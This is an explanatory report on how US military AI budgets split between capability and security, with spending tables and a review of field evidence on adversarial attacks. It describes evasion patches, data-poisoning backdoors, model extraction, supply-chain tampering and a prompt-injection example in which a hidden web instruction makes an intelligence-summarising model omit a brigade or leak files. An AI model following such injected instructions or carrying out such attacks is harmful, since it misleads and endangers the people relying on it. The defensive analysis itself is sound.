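# Balancing security and capability in military AI research budgets

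## What does it mean to secure military AI, and who decides what is spent on it?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise objects in images, steer drones, plan operations and summarise intelligence. Most of it uses machine learning: engineers train a model, which is a large mathematical function, on labelled examples until its answers match the labels, rather than writing rules for what a tank looks like. Armed forces buy these systems largely for speed. The US-Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, the attacking forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform from Palantir, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven has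 cut the time needed to plan a strike from hours or days to minutes.

Capability work makes a military AI system do more, or do it faster or more accurately. AI security work protects the system from people who want to fool, steal or sabotage it. Both need money, engineers and time on test ranges, so a defence ministry that wants both has to choose how much of each to fund and which to fund first. Most of the public evidence about that choice comes from the United States.

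### What counts as AI security

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security that President Trump issued on 5 June 2026, contains the US government's current definition of AI security. It defines the term as "appropriate protection mechanisms across the AI technology stack", from a system's design to its deployment, to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional aims of computer security. For a drone that recognises vehicles, confidentiality means that an enemy cannot learn how the model works or which images it was trained on. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model or steered its answers. Availability means that the software runs when the unit needs it. The stack consists of the model, the chips, servers and networks, the pipelines that collect and label data, the protective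 measures, and the application that a soldier sees on a screen.

This definition is wide enough to cover both firewalls around a data centre and research into why a patch of paint can make an image model mistake a tank for a car. Anyone who adds up spending on AI security therefore has to know which layers of the stack each figure includes.

Security overlaps with reliability, robustness and assurance. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, in given conditions; a drone whose software crashes on every tenth flight is unreliable even if nobody attacks it. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions change or an enemy interferes. The White House's definition stresses changing conditions, while researchers who study attacks tend to stress the enemy. Assurance is evidence that a system will work as intended, including under attack. Some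 of it comes from ordinary testing and some from red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses. By paying for assurance, a commander can learn how easily somebody could fool a drone, but the spending does not in itself make the drone harder to fool.

Alignment, a term from civilian AI research, concerns whether a model pursues the goals its makers and users intend. The nearest official term is "steerability", the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. A related term, "controllability", is the ability to monitor and correct a system. Alignment is independent of protection against theft, so a closely guarded model can still pursue the wrong goal.

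The line between AI security and ordinary cybersecurity is harder to draw. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, applies the term in its title only to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems, and leaves break-ins to the computers that host a model to older taxonomies. A military system needs protection from both, but the remedies differ. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop that Georgetown and Stanford researchers convened, explains why. Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by rewriting the faulty code and sending out a patch. A model's weakness arises from the way the training data and the training algorithm interact, so engineers often cannot predict it before training ends, and afterwards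 they cannot test every possible input. Removing the weakness may require expensive retraining, make the model worse at its normal job, or not be feasible at all.

Weaknesses can also appear or disappear when units retrain a model on new data, so an attack or defence that works on one version may fail on the next. It is sometimes unclear what counts as an attack. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person who wears sunglasses to defeat facial recognition. A camouflage net over a truck raises the same difficulty, since armies hid vehicles from human observers long before image-recognition models existed. Because complete repair is often impossible, the workshop's participants expected operators to keep using systems with known weaknesses and to limit the damage instead. Cryptographers can prove some of their methods secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that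 no such proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that people tend to adopt defences because they appear to work. Spending on AI security is therefore closer to ongoing maintenance than to a one-time purchase.

### How an enemy attacks a model

A small reconnaissance drone, for example, might use a model to mark each vehicle in its camera feed and label it "tank", "truck" or "car". A contractor would have trained the model on hand-labelled aerial photographs.

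An evasion attack alters a trained model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, an enemy crew might fix a printed panel to the roof of a tank so that the model labels it a car, though a person watching the same video still sees a tank. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can calculate which changes to the image push the answer furthest towards "car". In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works but can submit images and see how the labels change. Because the panel has to work from different heights and angles, the attacker optimises the pattern over a range of simulated views instead of a single photograph. Vassilev and colleagues cite civilian examples in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made image models classify stop signs as speed limit signs.

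Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds or changes photographs in the model's training data. A crude version lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of images, which engineers have a fair chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to notice. For example, the attacker adds pictures of tanks with a white square on the hull, labelled "car", and the model learns to associate the square with cars. It still recognises ordinary tanks and passes ordinary tests, because the test images contain no white squares. If the enemy later paints white squares on its tanks, the model mistakes them for cars. The attacker needs access to the training data beforehand and to the scene in front of the camera afterwards.

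An enemy can steal a model by simple means, such as breaking into the contractor's network or picking up a downed drone. An enemy who can only query the model may still work out details of its structure and parameters from the answers, a technique called model extraction. The thief gains a capability that the other side paid for and the knowledge needed for a white-box evasion attack. Related attacks recover facts about the training data, which for a military model could include the places that a reconnaissance service has been photographing.

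Suppliers also create risks. The drone's maker may start from a vision model that another firm trained, add open-source code libraries, and run the result on a third company's chips. A hostile or infiltrated supplier can hide a backdoor in the model or alter the training code, and the contractor will install the flaw with the rest of the product. A friendly supplier can also threaten availability if it keeps the power to switch the product off. For this reason, the White House says that commercial companies, as well as adversaries, must not be able to disable or secretly alter a system that troops depend on.

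Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. The attack works because the model receives its users' instructions and the documents as one run of text and cannot reliably distinguish between them. Suppose an intelligence staff uses a model to summarise intercepted messages, news reports and web pages. An attacker with no access to the model or the military network could add an instruction to a web page, invisible to human visitors, to leave a certain brigade out of the summary. If the model can also search files or send messages, it may follow hidden instructions to disclose what it finds.

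Systems of both sorts also fail with no attacker involved. A model trained on summer photographs, for example, may miss a tank under snow. DARPA's *SABER*, a programme of the Pentagon's advanced research agency to build a red team for battlefield AI, notes that much work has gone into such natural losses of performance, while the department still has limited means of checking its deployed systems for weaknesses an enemy could exploit. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 killed 123 children, and an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly attributed it to outdated intelligence, cuts in the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in "Outdated Intelligence, Stale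 Imagery", and Semafor's sources blamed people working from old information. None of these accounts involves an enemy interfering with the system. The remedies for such a failure are fresher imagery and more reviewers, and money for protection against tampering would not have bought either.

### How the money moves

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pays for new technology mainly through the part of its budget called research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E). Congress provided $143.7 billion for RDT&E in fiscal year 2025, for technology of every kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists eight categories of RDT&E work, which run roughly from the laboratory to military units. Separate accounts pay for buying and running equipment. Each of these could fund some form of security, as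 the drone example shows.

| Money | What it pays for | Security it could buy for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | Scientific knowledge with no product in view | Study of why image models are open to evasion |
| Applied research (6.2) | Knowledge for a general military need | Methods for spotting poisoned photographs |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | Trials of new technology | A field trial of a hardened recognition model |
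| Prototypes (6.4) and system development (6.5) | The design of a particular drone | Checks on suppliers, protected training data, red-team attacks on the prototype |
| Management support (6.6) | Facilities and staff for the other categories | Shared test ranges |
| Operational system development (6.7) | Upgrades to systems in service or cleared for full production | A retrofit, such as a retrained model |
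| Software pilot programmes (6.8) | Purchase, upkeep and modernisation of software | Frequent security updates |
| Procurement | Finished drones | Tamper-resistant hardware |
| Operation and maintenance | Daily use, repair, many software services | Monitoring and repeat testing |

Security spending buys different things at each stage in the table. Early research produces knowledge that many programmes can share, but it doesn't make any drone safer until somebody applies it. During design, engineers can still choose another supplier or another chip. After that, they have to retrofit security to whatever hardware the force already owns. Upgrades to systems in or near service took the largest share of the main RDT&E accounts in 2025, at 37 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the three research categories at the top of the table.

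Software fits this scheme badly. According to *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026), most command software now in use is funded from operation and maintenance money, and the special software category remains a limited pilot. AI tools therefore compete with flying hours and repairs for the same money, and a research budget leaves out much of what the Pentagon spends on AI. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells command software and would gain from the extra funding the article calls for, but the article's account of the rules does not depend on that.

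Programme offices in the armed services propose sums, the Pentagon's leadership and the White House budget office revise them, and the president sends Congress a request. Congress then passes two laws. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which the armed services committees draft each year, sets policy and authorises spending. Congress can use it to order the Pentagon to test its AI systems against attack, but the act does not provide the money. That comes from the defence appropriations act, which different committees draft and which puts money into accounts and, within them, into "program elements" for particular activities. Congress can also add funds outside this cycle, as it did in 2025 with a reconciliation law, a special budget measure that gave defence $156.2 billion to spend by September 2029.

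A plan for better security can therefore fail in several places. The services may never ask for the money, or Congress may authorise the work and not fund it. The president cannot fund it alone, and the White House's instruction to agencies to prioritise research on reliable and robust AI is "subject to the availability of appropriations". Security often has no budget line for anyone to defend, because the cost of a contractor's security engineers is included in the price of the whole drone. Budget labels can also hide security spending. In the White House's June 2026 emergency request to Congress, Lackey found $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy" but no detail of which capabilities it would fund, so outsiders could not tell how much was for protection and how much for new abilities.

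Private companies make some security decisions before the military buys their technology. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Pentagon increasingly relies on technology developed for commercial markets. The developer of a commercial language model, for example, has already decided how to protect the training data and the model's parameters. The military can write conditions into the contract, test the model, or refuse to buy it.

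### What "slowing" can mean

Proposals to slow military AI until engineers can secure it may refer to quite different stages of this process, with different costs.

One possibility is that the Pentagon would cut early capability research, such as work on sharper vehicle recognition, and either spend the money on security or leave it unspent. No unit would lose a weapon this year, because the results were years from use. The loss would come later and take a long time to reverse, since research teams disperse when their funding stops. But where commercial laboratories pursue the same question, a cut in military research might hardly slow the technology.

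Delaying development means holding a particular system at an early stage until its designers meet a condition. For example, a drone might stay a prototype until its designers can show where every training photograph came from. Other research continues, and the delayed programme still pays its engineers while they wait.

Delaying fielding does not slow research and development. A drone may be finished, and perhaps already in a warehouse, but no unit receives it until a red team has tried to fool it and someone in authority has accepted the result. Meanwhile, soldiers go without a tool that exists, which can do them serious harm in wartime. This delay is also the easiest to end, because the drone has already been built and a minister can release it in an emergency.

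An objection to one of these policies may not apply to another. For example, the fear that a rival will pull ahead in research has little bearing on a two-month wait for a red-team test. The distinction between development and fielding is also less clear for software, because a unit may receive a new version of a model every few weeks. Holding back an update leaves soldiers with the previous version and any weaknesses the update would have removed.

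## How much is spent on security compared with capability?

The Pentagon announces totals for autonomous systems and for AI, but not for AI security. The few security projects with public prices mostly cost in the low millions of dollars, while requests for capability run to tens of billions. Nobody outside the department can say how large the real gap is, because much security spending is included in the budgets of larger programmes, and much of the money labelled AI or autonomy pays for airframes and buildings.

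### What the Pentagon has requested for capability

At the Department of Defense's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, a reporter asked how much the department was requesting for AI in total and how that compared with the year before. Neither official who answered gave a total for AI. One gave a figure of $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", which the department was listing separately for the first time, and a Navy official added that AI was part of many of the service's weapon systems.

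Aircraft, some autonomous and some flown remotely, account for $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion. Another $1.7 billion is for surface vessels, $210 million for ground vehicles, and $1.2 billion for software that lets the machines work together. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* gives $734 million for underwater systems, which fits the total. The briefing transcript gives $7.34 million, which would leave the parts well short of it.

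A good deal of this money pays for ordinary engineering. The Navy's share includes three MQ-25 tanker aircraft, for example, and the price of any drone covers its engine and radio as well as its software. The categories also leave no obvious place for AI unrelated to vehicles, such as a model that summarises intelligence. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) nevertheless presented the sum as an investment in AI and autonomy. It listed a further $200 million for AI and automation, which officials at the briefing had described as money for speeding up the department's financial audits.

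The request for fiscal year 2027 is several times larger. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control, most of it for government-owned computing. It also lists $54.0 billion for autonomous systems, most of it for the Drone Dominance initiative, which the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides into five parts.

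| Item in the FY2027 request | $ billion | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Computing, from central data centres to portable units |
| AI integration | 6.8 | AI tools in platforms, systems and office work |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network | 2.3 | Software for joint command and control |
| AI research and development | 2.2 | New AI methods and capabilities |
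| Drone Dominance: purchases | 16.9 | Unmanned systems for air, land and sea |
| Drone Dominance: counter-drone | 14.4 | Defence of more than 250 sites against enemy drones |
| Drone Dominance: logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites, containers and transport |
| Drone Dominance: collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software and interfaces that let drones work together |
| Drone Dominance: force generation | 4.3 | Staff, exercises, integration and upkeep |

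Software for collaborative autonomy makes up about 8 per cent of Drone Dominance. The counter-drone money pays for protecting bases from enemy aircraft, not for securing the Pentagon's own AI models. The totals for Drone Dominance ($53.6 billion) and autonomous systems ($54.0 billion) are similar, but only $39.2 billion is counted in both. The autonomy total excludes the counter-drone part of Drone Dominance and includes other programmes.

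Press reports give a similar sum for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as the replacement for Replicator, an earlier effort to field cheap drones in large numbers. DefenseScoop (2026) found in a Pentagon research budget document that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026 and that the department wanted up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027, about 240 times as much. The DAWG and Drone Dominance requests are probably largely the same money.

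Congress has shown little sign of providing the Drone Dominance money or the $46 billion for AI infrastructure. All of it belongs to a $350 billion package that the Pentagon requested outside the yearly appropriations, through a reconciliation law like the one passed in 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that this was the second year in a row that the administration's request assumed such a law. *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were already doubtful by June 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if the package failed, the department would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to keep its spending on cheap drones, according to *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026).

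In November, Senate appropriators offered far less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the DAWG, spread across the armed services. The $3 billion is between 5 and 6 per cent of the $54.6 billion. The bill was still a committee draft on 15 November, the date on the committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026).

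In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee objected more to the method of funding than to drones. It argued that core priorities need steady yearly money, and noted that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress passed them. The money in the 2027 request may therefore arrive years late or not at all, so it is safer to divide security spending by the 2026 figures.

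### Which security projects have a public price

The clearest example of AI security research is DARPA's SABER red-team programme. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million to develop tools and techniques for the programme. That figure covers only one company's contract and may not be a yearly amount.

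The Army started a Counter AI Applied Research project in fiscal year 2026 to develop trusted machine learning and counter adversarial threats. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* gives a figure only for the budget line that contains the project. That line is $13.7 million, which is also meant to cover target recognition, predictive maintenance, intelligence analysis and the management of soldiers' careers, so counter-AI research must cost less than that, possibly much less. The Army added the project while cutting the budget line, which had already fallen from $23.7 million in 2024 to $20.3 million in 2025.

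A third item is the Army's Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance, a consortium of Army laboratories, companies and universities. Its budget has barely changed, from $5.459 million in 2024 to $5.525 million in 2025 and a request for $5.463 million in 2026, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning*. The 2026 request is for a single project on resilience against adversaries. Some of that project fits the definition of AI security, since its researchers study how an attacker could manipulate learning algorithms. They also work on using machine learning to detect intruders in Army networks, which falls outside that definition because it uses AI to protect other systems. The budget does not show how much of the $5.5 million goes to each kind of work.

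Comparing a single budget line across years can mislead when projects move between lines. The Army's wider line for research alliances falls by nearly half, from $57.7 million in 2025 to $29.7 million in 2026. Forecast International attributes the drop to a transfer of projects into an electronic warfare programme, where the Army requested $57.9 million for a new set of alliances.

The National Security Agency opened an AI Security Center in 2023, but the United States publishes only totals for its intelligence budgets, so the centre's budget is not public. It may well be one of the larger items of security spending.

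Cybersecurity budgets are much larger. Officials announced $15.1 billion for 2026, and the 2027 request is $20.5 billion. These totals do not measure spending on AI security. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes offensive cyber operations in the 2027 total, along with protection for weapons, office networks and suppliers, without giving a breakdown. Some of the money surely protects computers that run AI models, but possibly very little addresses the statistical weaknesses that distinguish machine learning from other software.

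The capability totals also include some security spending. The four items that the Department of War lists under AI and command and control add up to $57.3 billion of the $58.5 billion, and none is for AI security. Yet in the same book the department promises "secure, hardened data centers" for the AI infrastructure, and resources to test autonomous systems and evaluate AI tools as people use them, without giving a price for either. If 5% of the infrastructure money went to securing the data centres, that would be $2.3 billion, about a hundred times the public cost of the three research items above.

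The Department of War has meanwhile requested less funding of the kind that supports the two Army projects. Its 2027 request was $2.1 billion for basic research, down from $2.4 billion, and $6.1 billion for applied research, down from $7.9 billion. The request fell partly because the department had one-off money in 2026 that let it start work early, and partly because it decided to move $1.5 billion out of research it considered underperforming or unrelated to defence. Neither explanation shows how security projects in particular were affected.

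### Why the counts disagree

Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) put the Pentagon's request for programmes related to AI and machine learning at $20.9 billion. That is more than eleven times the Pentagon's own headline figure for AI in that period, which was about $1.8 billion.

Most of the difference comes from the unit of counting. Deltek, a market research firm for government contractors, searches the budget books for keywords and adds up the full cost of every matching programme. For example, a $300 million missile programme with a $5 million machine-learning component would add $300 million to the total. The firm acknowledges this and says the published data do not let it separate AI from the rest. The method suits its customers, who want to know where contracts might appear, but it gives a very poor estimate of what the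 Pentagon spends on AI.

Searching budgets by keyword also produces false trends. Deltek's total for 2025 was $2.4 billion below the 2023 level, even though the number of matching programmes had grown. One or two large programmes in each armed service had shrunk, including an Army missile defence programme, and the money they lost may have had nothing to do with AI. Sherman (2025) used a similar search in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* and found terms for autonomy and remote operation in 62 procurement documents and 286 others. Anyone looking for the security component of the $13.4 billion would have to read all 348 documents.

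The emergency request of June 2026 poses a different labelling problem because it includes $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The defence part of the request totalled $67.1 billion, including $21 billion to replenish munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs, according to Lackey. An analyst who assigned just 1 per cent of the $5.1 billion to AI security would add $51 million, more than double the public cost of the three research items, but the request contains no evidence that supports 1 per cent over 0 or 50.

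The most careful public attempt to deal with these problems is now six years old. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed the fiscal year 2020 budgets of the armed services and DARPA for basic research, applied research and advanced technology development. It divided these budgets into 143 program elements, 674 projects within them, and 2,312 smaller components, then searched the descriptions for two lists of keywords. The search marked 789 components as related to autonomy and 287 as related to AI, with 198 in both groups.

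Estimating spending on those components was harder. Adding up whole program elements includes unrelated work and misses AI projects inside elements whose descriptions don't mention AI. Adding up components is more precise, but some projects have no published costs at that level, so the sum is probably too low. The researchers calculated both, along with a maximum that combines matching elements with any matching projects and components found elsewhere. Their figures for AI over fiscal years 2018 to 2020 add up to about $5.9 billion by component, $5.9 billion by program element, and $11.6 billion at the maximum.

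The first two totals agree by coincidence. For advanced technology development, the component method gives $1.28 billion and the element method $201 million. For DARPA, the component method gives $1.6 billion and the element method $3.1 billion, so the error is in the opposite direction. One Air Force programme for university research shows how the element method can give the higher total. The programme's description names AI among several priorities, so the whole element, worth $1.15 billion over seven years, counts as AI even though none of its six components contained an AI keyword.

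Konaev and colleagues also searched for the word "trust", which appeared in 18 of the 789 autonomy components and 11 of the 287 AI components. They were interested in whether soldiers would rely on machines as partners, and their keyword lists had no terms for poisoned data, evasion attacks or red teams. The study shows that few project descriptions mentioned trust in 2020, but it does not measure AI security, since the description of a project on defending models from attack could easily omit the word.

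Later counts by Deltek and Sherman updated the capability figures but did not separate out security. To repeat the CSET study for security, researchers would need a new list of keywords and people to read every match. These readers would have to sort the matches into protection of AI, use of AI to protect networks, and capability work that includes some protection. A search for "adversarial", for instance, would return generative adversarial networks, a common way of producing artificial images, and a Navy project whose AI should function in an "adversarial environment", which might only mean a battlefield with jamming. "Robustness" appears in an Army description of target recognition, where it means reliable performance in general.

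A repeat of the 2020 study would also have to look beyond research, because the original left out prototypes, upgrades, procurement, and operation and maintenance, which include most retrofits. The budget books do not show how much of a contractor's price goes to security. The Pentagon would have to require companies to report that cost separately and agree with them on what to count, since some work serves both purposes. Cleaning training data, for example, improves accuracy and may also remove poisoned images. Konaev and colleagues warned that programme managers might add AI terms to the budget descriptions of projects with little AI in them, and the same could happen with security terms if Congress began to reward them.

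### A worked ratio for 2026

The three security items with a public price total roughly $23.1 million. The cyber research alliance accounts for $5.5 million. The Army's counter-AI project has no separate figure, so the total includes the whole $13.7 million budget line that contains it. The total also includes the full $3.9 million SABER contract, as if DARPA paid it all in one year. Both choices make the security figure higher than it would otherwise be. Compared with the $13.4 billion request for autonomy, the total is about $1.72 for security for every $1,000 for capability.

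Other defensible choices give very different answers.

| Counted as security | Counted as capability | Security per $1,000 of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Three research items, $23.1 million | All autonomy, $13.4 billion | $1.72 |
| Three research items, $23.1 million | Autonomy software only, $1.2 billion | $19 |
| All cybersecurity, $15.1 billion | All autonomy, $13.4 billion | $1,127 |

The first row exaggerates the imbalance because it compares early research with a total that includes finished aircraft. The second is fairer because it leaves out the aircraft, but it still compares laboratory work with software that may be close to fielding. The third counts all Pentagon cybersecurity spending as AI security, so the department appears to spend more on protection than on autonomy. A critic and a defender of the Pentagon could each find an accurate figure in the table to support their view.

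All three rows leave out the AI Security Center, classified projects, the rest of SABER, and what contractors spend to protect their products. They also leave out past research such as GARD, a DARPA programme on defences against deceptive inputs, whose results later projects can reuse. On the capability side, the rows omit spending on AI outside the autonomy category, which the Pentagon did not total for 2026.

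The omissions could be large enough to change this comparison. Actual spending on AI security would have to be $670 million, 29 times the total for the three items, to reach 5 per cent of the autonomy request. Drone makers would reach that figure if they spent one dollar in twenty on securing their software and supply chains, which would not require a new budget line. Whether they do is unknown. The public figures are therefore decent evidence that spending on dedicated research into attacks against military AI is small, but weak evidence about how well the Pentagon protects the systems it buys.

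### Allies and China

Other governments reveal less. Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial government funding. That is more than the US Army's cyber alliance receives in a year, though the British sum is a starting grant, not an annual budget. The laboratory also covers hostile uses of AI, so only part of the money is for protecting AI systems. Even so, Britain has given AI security research a name and a public funding figure that legislators can follow from year to year, which the Pentagon has not done.

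The European Defence Fund, through which the European Union pays for joint defence research and development, began in 2021 with just under €8 billion for seven years. A group of NATO members has put €1 billion into a venture capital fund for start-ups. Both support AI alongside many other technologies, from space to energy, and neither total separates spending on capability from spending on security. To separate them, an analyst would have to read the individual European projects, and would face the same difficulty as in the United States, because a grant for a drone swarm can include work on resisting interference without listing its cost separately.

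China's government publishes a single defence figure each year, with no breakdown by programme, so the rough arithmetic above is impossible for China. Konaev and colleagues cite other CSET research which suggests that Chinese public spending on AI is heavily weighted towards applied research and experimental development. If the People's Liberation Army follows the same pattern, it may be funding little basic work on why models are vulnerable to attack. This is a guess drawn from general AI spending before 2020, and it would be unwise to base an American budget on it.

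## How likely are attacks on military AI to succeed?

Researchers fool image models easily in the laboratory, where they can alter the input directly and often have a copy of the model. In outdoor tests with printed patterns, some attacks have failed completely and others have crashed drones. Very little public evidence exists about attacks on weapons in service. DARPA started its SABER red-team programme partly because nobody had "practically demonstrated" such attacks in operational settings. How much a defence ministry should spend on protection depends on how often attacks that work in the laboratory also work in the field.

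### What an attacker needs to know

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its error, called the loss, smaller. An evasion attack leaves the parameters alone and changes the picture so that the loss grows. In the fast gradient sign method, an early and simple technique, the attacker works out for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the loss, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction:

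x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss and ε the size of the shift. The calculation requires θ, so an attacker who lacks it has to train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the altered picture also fools the real one.

In 2022, RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, measured how much less effective attacks are when the attacker lacks information. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small model to sort tiny photographs into ten classes, such as cars, ships and dogs. It labelled 73 per cent correctly. They then attacked the model repeatedly, giving the attacker one of five different amounts of information each time.

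| What the attacker has | Model's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so even the attacker with no inside knowledge left the model of little use. But the experiment probably understates the value of secrecy. The attacker's substitute data came from the same public collection as the defender's, and RAND's researchers suspected that the collection was so uniform that the two models were alike. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different camera, accuracy under attack rose by only two points. The attacker could also alter every pixel in an image, which is impossible for someone painting a real object.

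An attacker's knowledge of the target model mattered far more in a test of drones that follow a person. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on umbrellas to deceive the tracking software. On recorded video, patterns optimised against a particular tracking model scored 53.6 per cent on average against that model and 4.0 per cent against others, on a measure that combines strict and lenient definitions of success. A simpler version, which looked a little like a standing person, scored 33.9 and 13.1 per cent respectively.

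A programme that keeps its model secret may therefore gain a lot of protection or hardly any, and it can't tell which from results on somebody else's model. RAND recommended that the Pentagon repeat the measurement on the models it uses. That would be fairly cheap, because it would need computers but no test range.

### What happens outdoors

*CBA* (2023) reviewed earlier work and found that most published attacks on aerial image models had been tested only digitally. An attacker in the field has to print the pattern, attach it to an object and wait for a camera to pass at an unknown height and angle.

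Zhang and colleagues tested whether printed patches on a Jeep could fool three vehicle-detection models. They had the Jeep filmed by drone in an area of dense foliage and high desert, with and without patches, from heights of up to 400 feet. The attackers had full knowledge of all three models. When the researchers added the patches digitally to test images, detection fell almost to zero. Outdoors, at about 100 feet, the patches caused the models to split the Jeep into two objects. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the patches stopped working. The baseline was also unreliable, since one model often labelled the Jeep a building when it had no patch.

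RAND concluded that hiding something from a distant surveillance aircraft might take a patch the size of a football field, which a moving vehicle could not carry. RAND adds that a patch effective in 99 per cent of video frames would still let the model identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, at 30 frames a second. This assumes that the patch fails independently in each frame. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a patch might work for a long stretch and then fail for another, and the average would be a poor guide to whether a drone could follow the vehicle.

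Height is also a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed unless the camera's resolution is known. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports results from about 40 and 60 metres (130 and 200 feet), with patches of roughly 119 by 84 centimetres on car roofs. The attacker again knew the model. From 40 metres, the roof patches cut the model's confidence that an object was present to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. From 60 metres, the figures were 21, 51 and 75 per cent, depending on the car and the light. Strips laid on the ground around the car reduced confidence the most in simulation but were less effective than roof patches in the street tests, probably because of small errors in placement.

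These numbers are weaker evidence about current systems than the paper's date suggests. Its table of outdoor results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may be several years old, and the detection model, YOLOv3, dates from 2018. Lower confidence also does not always mean a missed car, because the software still reports a detection if its confidence stays above a set threshold.

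Attacks have worked better in tests on commercial drones at short range. A drone that follows a person moves to keep the box its software draws around that person at a constant size. If the person walks away, the box shrinks and the drone moves forward. Xie and colleagues' patterned umbrella makes the tracker lock onto a small part of the pattern, so the box shrinks although nobody has moved, and the drone flies towards whoever is holding the umbrella.

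Without inside knowledge of the software, they tested the umbrella on three drones, in ten flights each. A DJI Mini 4 Pro that started 12 metres away came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights, but never crashed. A DJI Neo and a HoverAir, which follow from about 2 metres, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the printed designs worked. Ten flights is also a small sample, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for six successes in ten runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

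Existing defences were of limited help. On recorded video, a method that checks for implausible movement raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases against the basic pattern, but in 2.8 per cent after Xie and colleagues redesigned the pattern to evade it.

An attacker can also attack the model through its sensor. In *Banshee* (2026), researchers used sound to disturb the stabilised camera mount of an industrial drone, which made its built-in tracker switch to another target in 60 per cent of flight trials. Again, they did not need to know how the software worked. Some attempts failed because outdoor conditions made the sound hard to control, and the researchers did not treat these failures as evidence that the drone could resist the attack.

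The evidence differs by type of mission. A printed pattern does little to hide a vehicle from an aircraft many kilometres away. It may help a good deal when a small drone is following a person or vehicle at 10 metres, at least if the drone uses commercial software. Military trackers could be harder to fool, but no public tests show whether they are.

### Which of RAND's arguments still hold

The RAND study is the main sceptical assessment of the threat. It considers a scenario in which US forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted radio traffic, while the enemy tries to keep it hidden. It concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, because they require a lot of knowledge, are hard to deliver, and usually work no better than a cheaper method available to the enemy.

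Experiments give some support to the argument about cheaper methods. RAND tested software that identified the speaker in 82 per cent of Mandarin recordings, on average. Specially calculated noise, inaudible to a listener, reduced this to 70 per cent, while ordinary static reduced it to 56 per cent and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison puts the calculated noise at a disadvantage, because it was designed to defeat transcription software rather than speaker identification. Woo and Lee's simulations offer cleaner evidence. A roof patch of random colours cut their model's detection score from 56 to 20 and the optimised patch cut it to 6, so most of the drop came from covering the roof.

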